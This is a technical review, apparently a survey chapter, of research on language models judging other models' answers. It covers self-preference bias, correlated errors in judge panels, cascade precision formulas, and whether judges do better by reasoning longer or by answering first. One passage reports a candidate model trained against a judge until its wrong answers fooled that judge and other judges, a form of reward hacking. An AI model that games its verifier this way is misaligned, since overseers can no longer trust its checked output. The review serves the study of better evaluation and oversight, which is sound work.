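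In *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026), five judges agreed more often about weaker models' answers, which were often so clearly wrong that all five rejected them. Answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best of the four candidates, were closer to the line between passing and failing. Agreement among the judges doesn't establish that they were right.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closest to repeating the full design. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. The analysis accounts for differences in how lenient the judges are and how easy each candidate's errors are to accept. Every judge was still more likely to accept its own errors, so a comparison of strong and weak candidates needs to treat self-judging separately.

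Slightly older judges can still be useful for measuring newer models when they compare many pairs of answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used leading models from one half-year to compare answers and predict the capabilities of 16 models released in the next half-year. Pairwise judging predicted these capabilities better than absolute scores did, and the choice of judge among the three strongest older models made little difference. Errors in individual verdicts can partly cancel out over many comparisons, but not when a judge has to decide whether one particular answer is safe to use.

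## Judges that share training with the model they judge, and panels of judges

A model judging its own wrong answer has already missed the mistake once and may miss it again. Lu and colleagues compared self-judging with same-family and cross-family judging, using 37 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks covered logic puzzles, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Both the judges and the models they judged reasoned before answering.

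The main comparison used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Verifier gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the gain from self-judging was negligible. Models that solved more problems were more useful as judges of other families, but no more useful as judges of themselves. They also tended to accept a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers, and a slightly smaller share of other families'.

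Part of this pattern follows from how verifier gain is calculated, because an accurate candidate leaves less room for improvement. When a strong model judges its own answers, they are more accurate on average than the answers it judges from other families.

False acceptance rates avoid this problem, but a strong model that judges itself also has to detect a strong model's mistakes, which the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study caught less often. The averages therefore mix the effects of shared training and the candidate's strength. "Cross-family" is also a loose label here, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as different families even though Alibaba developed both.

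Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They converted 12 models' solutions into numerical vectors that are close together when two texts have similar meanings, then averaged the closeness for each pair of models over all problems. Judges accepted more wrong answers from candidates whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within families (24 pairs) and across them (108 pairs). Across families, gains were also smaller when similarity was greater. Unlike CAPA, this measure doesn't adjust for accuracy.

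### Models that already check their work

Training for reasoning widened the difference between self-judging and cross-family judging. Lu and colleagues compared the trained Qwen models with their base versions. Average solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models wrongly rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones. Their gain from self-judging fell, while their gain from judging other families rose, especially for Qwen3.

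The researchers attribute this to reasoning models already checking their work while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and its usual way of checking catches 60. If it checks while solving, it corrects those 60 before giving an answer, and only the other 40 reach the judge. If the judge is the same model and checks in the same way, it will miss most of them. This would explain both the small gain and the high false acceptance rate. But the evidence comes from comparing four model families, and writing "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything. Qwen3's higher accuracy also left less room for improvement.

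Gains were also larger for Sudoku, school and competition mathematics, and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) than for general knowledge, graduate-level science and matrix multiplication. This fits the view that judges help most where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On questions of fact, a judge from another family helps mainly if it knows something the candidate doesn't.

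### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A judge that often picks its own answer over another model's may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

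The researchers calculated two rates from the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct:

- **Legitimate self-preference ratio:** of the pairs where the judge picked its own answer, the share where that answer was correct.
- **Harmful self-preference propensity:** of the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, the share where it still picked it.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5 72B had a legitimate ratio of 96.57% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both can be high because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 950 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in 50, and it picks its own answer in 940 of the pairs where it is correct and 43 of those where it is wrong. Then 940 of its 983 choices for itself are correct (96%), but it also picks itself in 86% of the pairs where it is wrong.

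Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three subjects. But when they were wrong, they tended to pick their own answer more often, particularly in mathematics and general knowledge. A strong model can therefore judge most comparisons involving its own work correctly and still be a poor choice for finding its own mistakes.

### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

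A harmful propensity of 86% doesn't establish that a judge favors its own answers, because it might have picked the same kind of wrong answer from any model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on questions where the judge's answer was wrong or worse than a reference model's. The judge compared its own answer with the reference model's, then compared another model's wrong or inferior answer with that same reference answer. If the judge favors its own work, it should pick its own bad answer more often than the other model's.

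Across 37,448 comparisons, the substitutes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. In half of the experiments, the remainder was not statistically significant. The table shows some of the results. A negative excess means the judge preferred other models' bad answers to its own.

| Judge and task | Questions | Average probability of picking its own bad answer | Excess over substitutes (points) |
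|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500 | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH-500 | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Individual judges differed from the average. About a third of the measured self-preference remained for Qwen2.5 72B on both benchmarks and for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU. These are among the most capable judges in the study, but they made few mistakes, so the samples are small.

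Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the measured effect to uncertainty, meaning that a judge that can't solve a question is partly guessing when it compares answers. Their finding that judges were about as uncertain about the substitutes as about their own answers supports this. But shared mistakes would produce a similar result. If another model makes the same mistake as the judge, the judge may find both answers equally convincing, and subtracting one rate from the other removes this effect too. Their results were consistent when they kept only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's.

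The experiment therefore separates a judge's preference for its own work from other causes, but it doesn't separate guessing from shared mistakes. In both cases the judge picks the wrong answer, so finding that little of the problem is self-preference doesn't make the judge any better at catching errors.

Some judges also rate their own work lower than equally good work by others. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in both presentation orders in only 19.3% of such pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. LongCat-Flash-Chat did so in 74.1%, against a baseline of 43.4%. Eight models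 significantly favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

The baseline is how often the judge consistently picked a designated answer from a pair written by two other models. Since either answer could be the designated one, the baseline is roughly half the rate at which the judge chose consistently. It corrects for inconsistent choices but not for style preferences, so a judge that likes long answers and also writes them would appear to favor itself, even if it favored other models' long answers just as much.

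### Why studies of self-preference disagree

Three studies of newer models reach very different results. In *Verification Mirage*, the six models accepted an average of 71.0% of their own wrong answers about medical images. When they judged both their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing who had written them, the adjusted odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher if the judge had written it.

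Suppose a judge accepts half of another model's wrong answers, which is odds of one to one. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept about 70% of comparable wrong answers of its own, and with a ratio of 8.53, about 90%.

Repeated mistakes probably explain much of this effect. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. A model that misreads a scan the same way twice will accept its earlier answer even if it has no preference for its own writing.

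*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) found almost no self-preference. Models read ten to twelve documents about a fictional military crisis and wrote a planning brief. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 each graded the same 216 briefs against pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. There were 1,257 requirements across ten scenarios.

For each pair of judges, the researchers measured how much higher one judge scored models from its own family than the other judge did, then subtracted the same difference for all other families. If a judge scores its own family 0.05 higher than the second judge does, and other families 0.04 higher, its excess is 0.01. The actual values ranged from −0.029 to +0.005, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. The largest bias, −0.029, was against the judge's own family, with Claude Opus 5 slightly harsher on Claude models.

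In contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight of its judges favored their own answers. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 real questions from physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers on five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them without being told which model wrote each one.

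The main measure, rank bias, is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The table compares rank bias with two other measures for five of the judges. Score bias is the same comparison using scores from 0 to 5, and win rate is how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

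| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (points) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet it ranked them much higher. This could happen if it scored all the models strictly but still ranked itself near the top. Rank bias is also a limited measure, because an answer that other judges already rank highly has little room to rise. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so Opus 5 could rank them only about one position higher, and its rank bias was nearly that large.

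Hiding the models' names didn't prevent the effect. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Ranking without the five criteria also made little difference. Judges from the same family favored that family's two answers by an average of 1.27 positions, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show whether a judge favors the other model's answer.

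The physicians had not finished their review, so the study can't show whether a judge or its seven peers ranked an answer more accurately. A judge may rank its own answer higher than its peers do because the answer contains correct information that they don't recognize.

The results most likely differ because some judges had to decide more for themselves than others. In *MA-Bench*, experts had already decided what a good brief must contain, such as a mention of the tension between protecting civilians now and a possible order for regime change. The judge only had to check whether the brief met these requirements. In the clinical study, the judge decided what made an answer good, and its own answers probably reflected the same standard. In the image study, the judge had to interpret the scan again. Krumdick and colleagues' references helped judges for a similar reason.

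However, specific requirements may not always eliminate self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which it persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria.

The studies also measured different things. *MA-Bench* compared total scores for model families, while the clinical study compared ranks for individual models. When several answers are close in quality, a slight preference can move one up several positions while barely changing its score. The image study included only wrong answers, where any tendency to repeat a mistake has the most effect.

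### Three judges with the same blind spot

A developer who can't find one reliable judge might use several. Suppose three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept a wrong answer $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time, and at least two accept it $3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$ of the time.

Now suppose that every judge accepts the same 200 of 1,000 wrong answers. Each judge also accepts a random 100 of the other 800, so its false acceptance rate is still 30%. The table shows how many of the 1,000 wrong answers are accepted.

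| | One judge | At least two of three accept | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 300 | 216 | 27 |
| Shared blind spot of 200 | 300 | 234 | 202 |
| Identical verdicts | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The shared blind spot makes little difference to a majority vote, which removes few errors even when the judges are independent. It matters much more when all three judges must accept an answer, because that rule lets through more than seven times as many errors as it would with independent judges. Requiring all three to accept also rejects more correct answers. If each judge independently accepts 90% of correct answers, a majority accepts 97.2% of them but all three accept only 72.9%.

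*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* gives a general formula for a system that returns an answer only if $k$ judges all accept it. Instead of a single false acceptance rate, each wrong answer has its own rate $f$, because some mistakes are more convincing than others. If judges accept every correct answer and the candidate is right with probability $p$, precision is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m_k}$$

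where $m_k$ is the average of $f^k$ over the wrong answers. Suppose half of the wrong answers never fool a judge and the other half fool each judge 60% of the time. The average rate is 30%, but two judges both accept 18% of the wrong answers instead of the 9% expected from independence. The first judge has already removed many of the easy errors, so the second sees mostly convincing ones.

The next table gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong when the candidate is right half the time and each judge's average false acceptance rate is 30%. In the last column, the correlation between two judges' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3.

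| Judges that must all accept | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With ten judges, assuming independence underestimates the failure rate about 3,000 times. In this example, more judges still help, because no wrong answer is certain to fool them all. If a share $s$ of wrong answers always passes, precision can never exceed

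$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,s}$$

With the blind spot from the first table, $s$ is 0.2. If the candidate is right half the time, precision is 76.9% with one judge and at most 83.3% with any number of judges.

Extra judges can reduce precision if they also reject correct answers. Suppose each judge in this example independently rejects 10% of correct answers. Precision is 75% with one judge and 79% with two, but falls to 64% with ten. Each new judge removes more correct answers, while the wrong answers in the blind spot always pass.

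The model treats all the judges as interchangeable, and its author tested it only on simulated data. A developer could estimate the correlation by having judges grade each of the candidate's known wrong answers at least twice. Estimating the ceiling is much harder, because a few repeated verdicts can't distinguish an answer that always passes from one that nearly always does.

### How many votes a panel is worth

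Experiments with real panels also find far less information than the number of judges suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts $n$ equally correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For ten judges and $\rho = 0.21$, this gives about 3.5 independent judges, as Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate commercial judges, including judges from different companies.

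This also affects rankings. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only when the researchers ignored shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a larger loss: nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.39 by the formula above. Giving some judges more weight than others couldn't raise the number of independent votes to three. The judges decided how pairs of short texts were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and 100 people had labeled each pair. People often disagree about such questions, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

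### One stronger judge instead of several weak ones

A stronger judge may remove more errors than a panel of weaker ones. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers every question and a judge sends rejected answers to a more expensive model. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. Matching GPT-4.1 would take a panel of four judges like GPT-4o mini that must all accept an answer, even if their errors were independent.

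GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues argue that this cancels the savings such systems are meant to provide. But even a perfect judge would have rejected 39%, so the cheap model's mistakes account for most of the lost savings. If GPT-4.1 caught 95% of those mistakes, about nine of every 46 rejected answers were correct.

The same study shows that choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove the effect of a capability gap. On easier mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter version. The rate leveled off for larger models.

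A judge's verdicts also can't show how many errors it misses. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections to its rejected answers. The system's error rate stayed near 3% according to the judge, GPT-4o mini, but was between 14% and 32% according to the answer key. The training had made the model worse, and the judge accepted many of the new mistakes. This was a single training run, but the problem is general because every wrong answer a judge accepts counts as correct in its own estimate. A panel whose judges all miss the same errors would also underestimate the error rate.

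### Judges built differently that make the same mistakes

Judges that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language model judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. The study used 5,003 judgments on essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and other texts that people had already graded.

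Three inexpensive judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek graded the same texts. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% based on how often these judges gave the same wrong answer in comparable cases. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

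Combining the judges therefore brought little benefit. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. Even with the best confidence threshold for each set of texts, the system beat the best single inexpensive judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Panels of judges did not significantly outperform the most accurate individual judge. The combined system could still save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision models.

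Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels. Among texts that several people graded, the graders disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The graders may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention, in which case clearer instructions could help more than another judge.

### A different check from the same model

*Verification Mirage* tests whether changing the question instead of the judge makes errors less alike. The model first answers the medical question again without seeing its earlier answer. If the two answers disagree, it turns the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as which side an abnormality is on. A fresh run of the same model answers that question without seeing either answer, and its observation decides whether the first answer stands.

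In an initial test, this procedure caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. It can't catch a mistake that the model repeats when it answers again, which is probably why it missed most of the wrong answers. A fuller version, MirageCheck, lowered the average false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the earlier answer, and also improved balanced accuracy.

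## Whether a judge does better by reasoning longer or by answering first

A developer can also try to improve a single judge by letting it reason for longer or by making it commit to its own answer before it grades the candidate model's. The two methods can look alike because a long chain of thought often includes an attempt at the problem, but their effects in experiments have been very different.

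### How developers train a judge to reason

Many earlier specialized judges learned by supervised fine-tuning. Two projects from 2025 used reinforcement learning instead, with rewards for correct verdicts.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to reason and then score two answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 had supplied the scores that counted as correct. The reward had four parts:

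| What the judge gets right | Points |
|---|---|
| Format of the reply | 1 (down to −1 for serious errors) |
| Which answer is better, or that they tie | 2 (−1.5 if wrong) |
| Closeness to GPT-4's scores | 1 for an exact match, 0.6 for a near match |
| A gap between the scores at least as wide as GPT-4's | 0.2 |

No part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound, only on the scores it leads to.

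The trained 7B judge agreed with human labels on 78.3% of about 1,000 comparisons. The same model agreed on 73.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 64.0% before any training. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, with no special training as a judge, reached 78.7%.

The advantage over fine-tuning was larger in categories where more comparisons needed reasoning. It was zero for office software, where 7% of comparisons needed reasoning, and 4.5 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) for entertainment, where 29% did. But there were only five categories, and the labels for "needs reasoning" came from automated ratings of doubtful quality. In one published example, the two answers to $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$ are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. The answer $x = 2$ was rated correct, and checking it was rated as needing little reasoning. But substituting 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is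 4.

Rewarding longer reasoning didn't help. When the researchers added a small bonus for chains of thought longer than 120 tokens (words or parts of words), agreement stayed at 78.3% and F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges in two stages. Each judge first learned to imitate explanations that stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had written for about 8,700 comparisons. It then wrote its own reasoning and got a reward of 1 for picking the right answer and −1 for picking the wrong one.

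Following its prompt, the judge sorts each question as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat questions, it writes weighted grading criteria and applies them to both answers. For reasoning questions, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. In a version without the first training stage, adding the sorting step raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 94.2% to 96.3%.

The researchers also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons to give only a verdict. The reasoning version scored 0.5 points higher on RewardBench, 3.7 higher on RM-Bench and 7.1 higher on RMB, three collections of answer pairs. Another *RM-R1* judge of the same size, built on a model already trained for long reasoning, scored 91.8% on the mathematics questions in RM-Bench, while the best earlier judge scored 73%.

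*RM-R1* has the judge solve problems before comparing answers. But both answers are already in the prompt when it starts, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it reaches its solution independently of them.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method, in which judges learn to check their reasoning by writing and running programs, then revise it based on the results. These judges outperformed strong reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when grading single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs.

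### When longer reasoning helps

Some models can either reason first or answer directly, so researchers can compare the two without retraining. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that Qwen3 judges were more accurate with reasoning on, even when the direct version had better prompts.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on *JudgeBench* and two versions of RewardBench, where the judge compares two answers without a reference answer. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made the verdicts worse. In some of the failures, the judge had considered things that were irrelevant to the question.

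*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. The study tested 16 judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on answers to eight sets of questions. In one setting, the judge had 10 tokens and replied with a single word. In the other, it could reason for up to 8,192 tokens. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. Three models that always reason could use only the longer setting, which left 13 for the comparison.

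Eight of the 13 judges were more accurate in mathematics with short verdicts, and eight of the 13 were more accurate on general tasks with long ones. The table gives accuracy with 10 tokens, then with 8,192. GSM-Plus and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, WinoGrande has questions about what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions.

| Judge | GSM-Plus | MATH | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
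|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96.0% / 85.5% | 91.3% / 79.5% | 58.5% / 65.7% | 61.6% / 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.2% / 94.5% | 93.1% / 90.9% | 64.4% / 85.4% | 56.4% / 80.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97.7% / 91.6% | 93.8% / 92.7% | 71.4% / 94.6% | 76.5% / 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4% / 89.7% | 91.1% / 89.4% | 91.6% / 75.5% | 82.7% / 77.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.0% / 90.3% | 92.1% / 91.9% | 93.9% / 92.7% | 86.0% / 85.5% |

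The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the *SLMJury* judges were given the reference answer, whereas a judge without one has to do the mathematics itself. Grading a mathematics answer against a reference mostly means comparing two numbers, and a longer chain of thought gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

Laddha and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 3B reasoned, its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps and missed the mismatch at the end. However, the short prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, so that instruction may explain part of the difference.

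Longer reasoning may have improved grading on WinoGrande by helping the judge identify which option a rambling response had picked. The researchers attribute the gains to the step-by-step reasoning needed to work out what a pronoun refers to, but the reference already gave the judge the right choice. The gains came mostly from judges that did poorly when they gave short verdicts. For the three best judges in the short setting, the two settings differed by less than one point on average across the general tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse on those tasks when it reasoned.

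Reasoning looked more useful for scoring open-ended conversations. Phi-4-Reasoning's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.22 for ordinary Phi-4. This difference may partly reflect a similarity between models that reason. On summaries that people had scored, ordinary Phi-4 did slightly better (0.52 against 0.48).

Newer models also differ in how much they gain from extra reasoning. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) had models grade 200 olympiad proofs against a reference proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions 84.0% of the time at both its default and high reasoning settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. The reasoning setting did make a large difference for gpt-oss-120B.

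### Committing to an answer before judging

None of these experiments controlled whether the judge's reasoning was its own or an echo of the answer in front of it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this directly. (This is Chenyu Zhou, who worked separately from Zhou, Xu and colleagues, whose study compared judges across stronger and weaker candidates.)

The candidate model, Qwen3 4B, answered grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. It had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which held its accuracy to about 21%. The same model judged the answers without a reference answer, and training then pushed the candidate toward answers the judge accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%.

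Zhou then had other judges grade the candidate's answers from before and after this training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The candidate had trained only against Qwen3 4B, but the other judges also accepted its new mistakes more often. Even the panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of them, and the average over three training runs was 65%. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47%. The panel therefore failed mainly because each judge accepted most of the wrong answers, and shared errors added about eight percentage points.

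On a sample of 128 problems, Zhou compared two ways of making Qwen3 4B solve a problem itself when judging an answer. The first prompt told the judge to solve the problem and to reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The second required the judge to write "My answer:" and give its own result before comparing, and the system accepted the candidate's answer only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, or roughly one wrong answer in the sample.

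The candidate's answer was in the prompt both times, so seeing it did not by itself cause the failure. Hiding the answer worked equally well. On the full test of 1,319 problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer accepted 1.0% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B also improved when it committed to its own answer first, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers.

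This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the order of steps. The commit-first judge couldn't forgive a mismatch, whereas the ordinary judge could use its discretion in scoring. The ordinary judge's original prompt told it to solve each problem independently, but its reply was limited to 256 tokens and its format listed the score before the explanation, so it may have had to score answers before writing out any working. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the judge actually doing that reasoning.

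### A limit on false acceptance by an independent judge

Zhou derives a simple bound that can reveal when an answer has swayed a judge. Suppose the judge works out its own answer independently and accepts the candidate's only if the two match exactly. Let $s$ be the judge's solving accuracy on the problems the candidate got wrong. If the candidate's answer is wrong and the judge accepts it, the judge must have reached the same wrong answer. It can't do that more often than it gets these problems wrong, so its false acceptance rate $f$ satisfies

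$$f \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3 4B solved about 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so judging independently would have given it a false acceptance rate of at most 7%. The judge told to recompute had a rate of 71.9%, about ten times as high. The answer shown must have affected its verdicts, either by influencing its working so that it reached the same result or by leading it to overlook a mismatch.

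The test can show that wrong answers swayed a judge, but it can't rule this out. A judge that solves 30% of the problems could accept up to 70% of wrong answers without exceeding the limit, so a rate of 60% wouldn't indicate whether the answers had swayed it. The judge's solving accuracy also has to be measured on the problems the candidate got wrong, because these are often harder than the rest.

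The bound also suggests that something similar happened in the study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, where Qwen2.5 72B accepted 83% of Qwen3 32B's wrong answers in mathematics. An independent judge could do that only if it got at least 83% of those problems wrong itself. But Qwen2.5 72B solved about 40% even of the problems that the study's models usually failed. Qwen3 32B's answers therefore probably swayed many of the verdicts, unless the problems Qwen3 32B got wrong were much harder than the ones the models usually failed.

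A judge reaches the limit only if it makes the candidate's exact mistake every time it is wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, calculate what happens when its mistakes are spread evenly instead. If a question has $k$ possible answers and the judge solves a share $c$ of such questions, then

$$a = c, \qquad f = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

where $a$ is its acceptance of correct answers. A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions would accept 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. If it shared all its mistakes with the candidate, it would accept 30% of the wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy would be 70%.

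Under this model, a judge has to answer more questions correctly than it would by guessing ($c > 1/k$) for its verdicts to be informative. Even that isn't enough when errors are shared, because $f$ can then be as high as $a$.

### Correct answers the judge can't find

The equation $a = c$ also shows a drawback of answering first. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own must reject every correct answer it can't find. This matters little when the candidate is weak, because the judge can solve most of what the candidate solves, but it can matter a great deal when the candidate is stronger.

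Suppose a judge solves 600 of 1,000 problems. A weaker candidate solves 400 and a stronger one 900. When the judge and a candidate are both wrong, they give the same answer a quarter of the time.

| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (accepted) | 380 | 580 |
| Only the candidate right (rejected) | 20 | 320 |
| Only the judge right (rejected) | 220 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer (accepted) | 95 | 20 |
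| Both wrong, different answers (rejected) | 285 | 60 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 95% | 64% |
| Error detection rate | 84% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 96.7% |
| Rejected answers that were correct | 4% | 80% |

If only precision matters, the judge is a good filter for the stronger candidate, because only 20 of the 600 answers it accepts are wrong. But it rejects 320 correct answers, and these are the ones for which someone would want a stronger model. However good the candidate becomes, the judge cannot accept more than 600 correct answers.

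In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, using its own answers as references made GPT-4o grade worse on the questions it had answered wrongly. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, gave 11 judges their own answers as references on a range of tasks. The correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly rose by an average of 0.35. This makes it easier to choose a judge by its solving ability, but it also makes the judge's grading depend more on whether it can solve the question.

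More recent models can mark correct answers down just as harshly when they compare them with a wrong one. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models including GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini marked physics answers against a deliberately false solution, and gave some correct answers almost no marks because they differed from it. However, the researchers supplied the false solution, and a judge might rely less on a wrong answer it had produced itself.

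Answering first also gives up the main advantage of checking over solving. Under a strict matching rule, a judge that had not found the factors itself would reject a correct factoring, even though it could have confirmed it with one multiplication. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their model to questions with a single answer and no quick way to check it. They also expect a judge to solve some problems better after reading the candidate's work, particularly when the answer helps it recall relevant information.

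### Harder problems

Zhou's main experiment was an ideal case for answering first because the judge was much stronger than the candidate, the reverse of a weak judge overseeing a strong model. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the candidate, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 21%.

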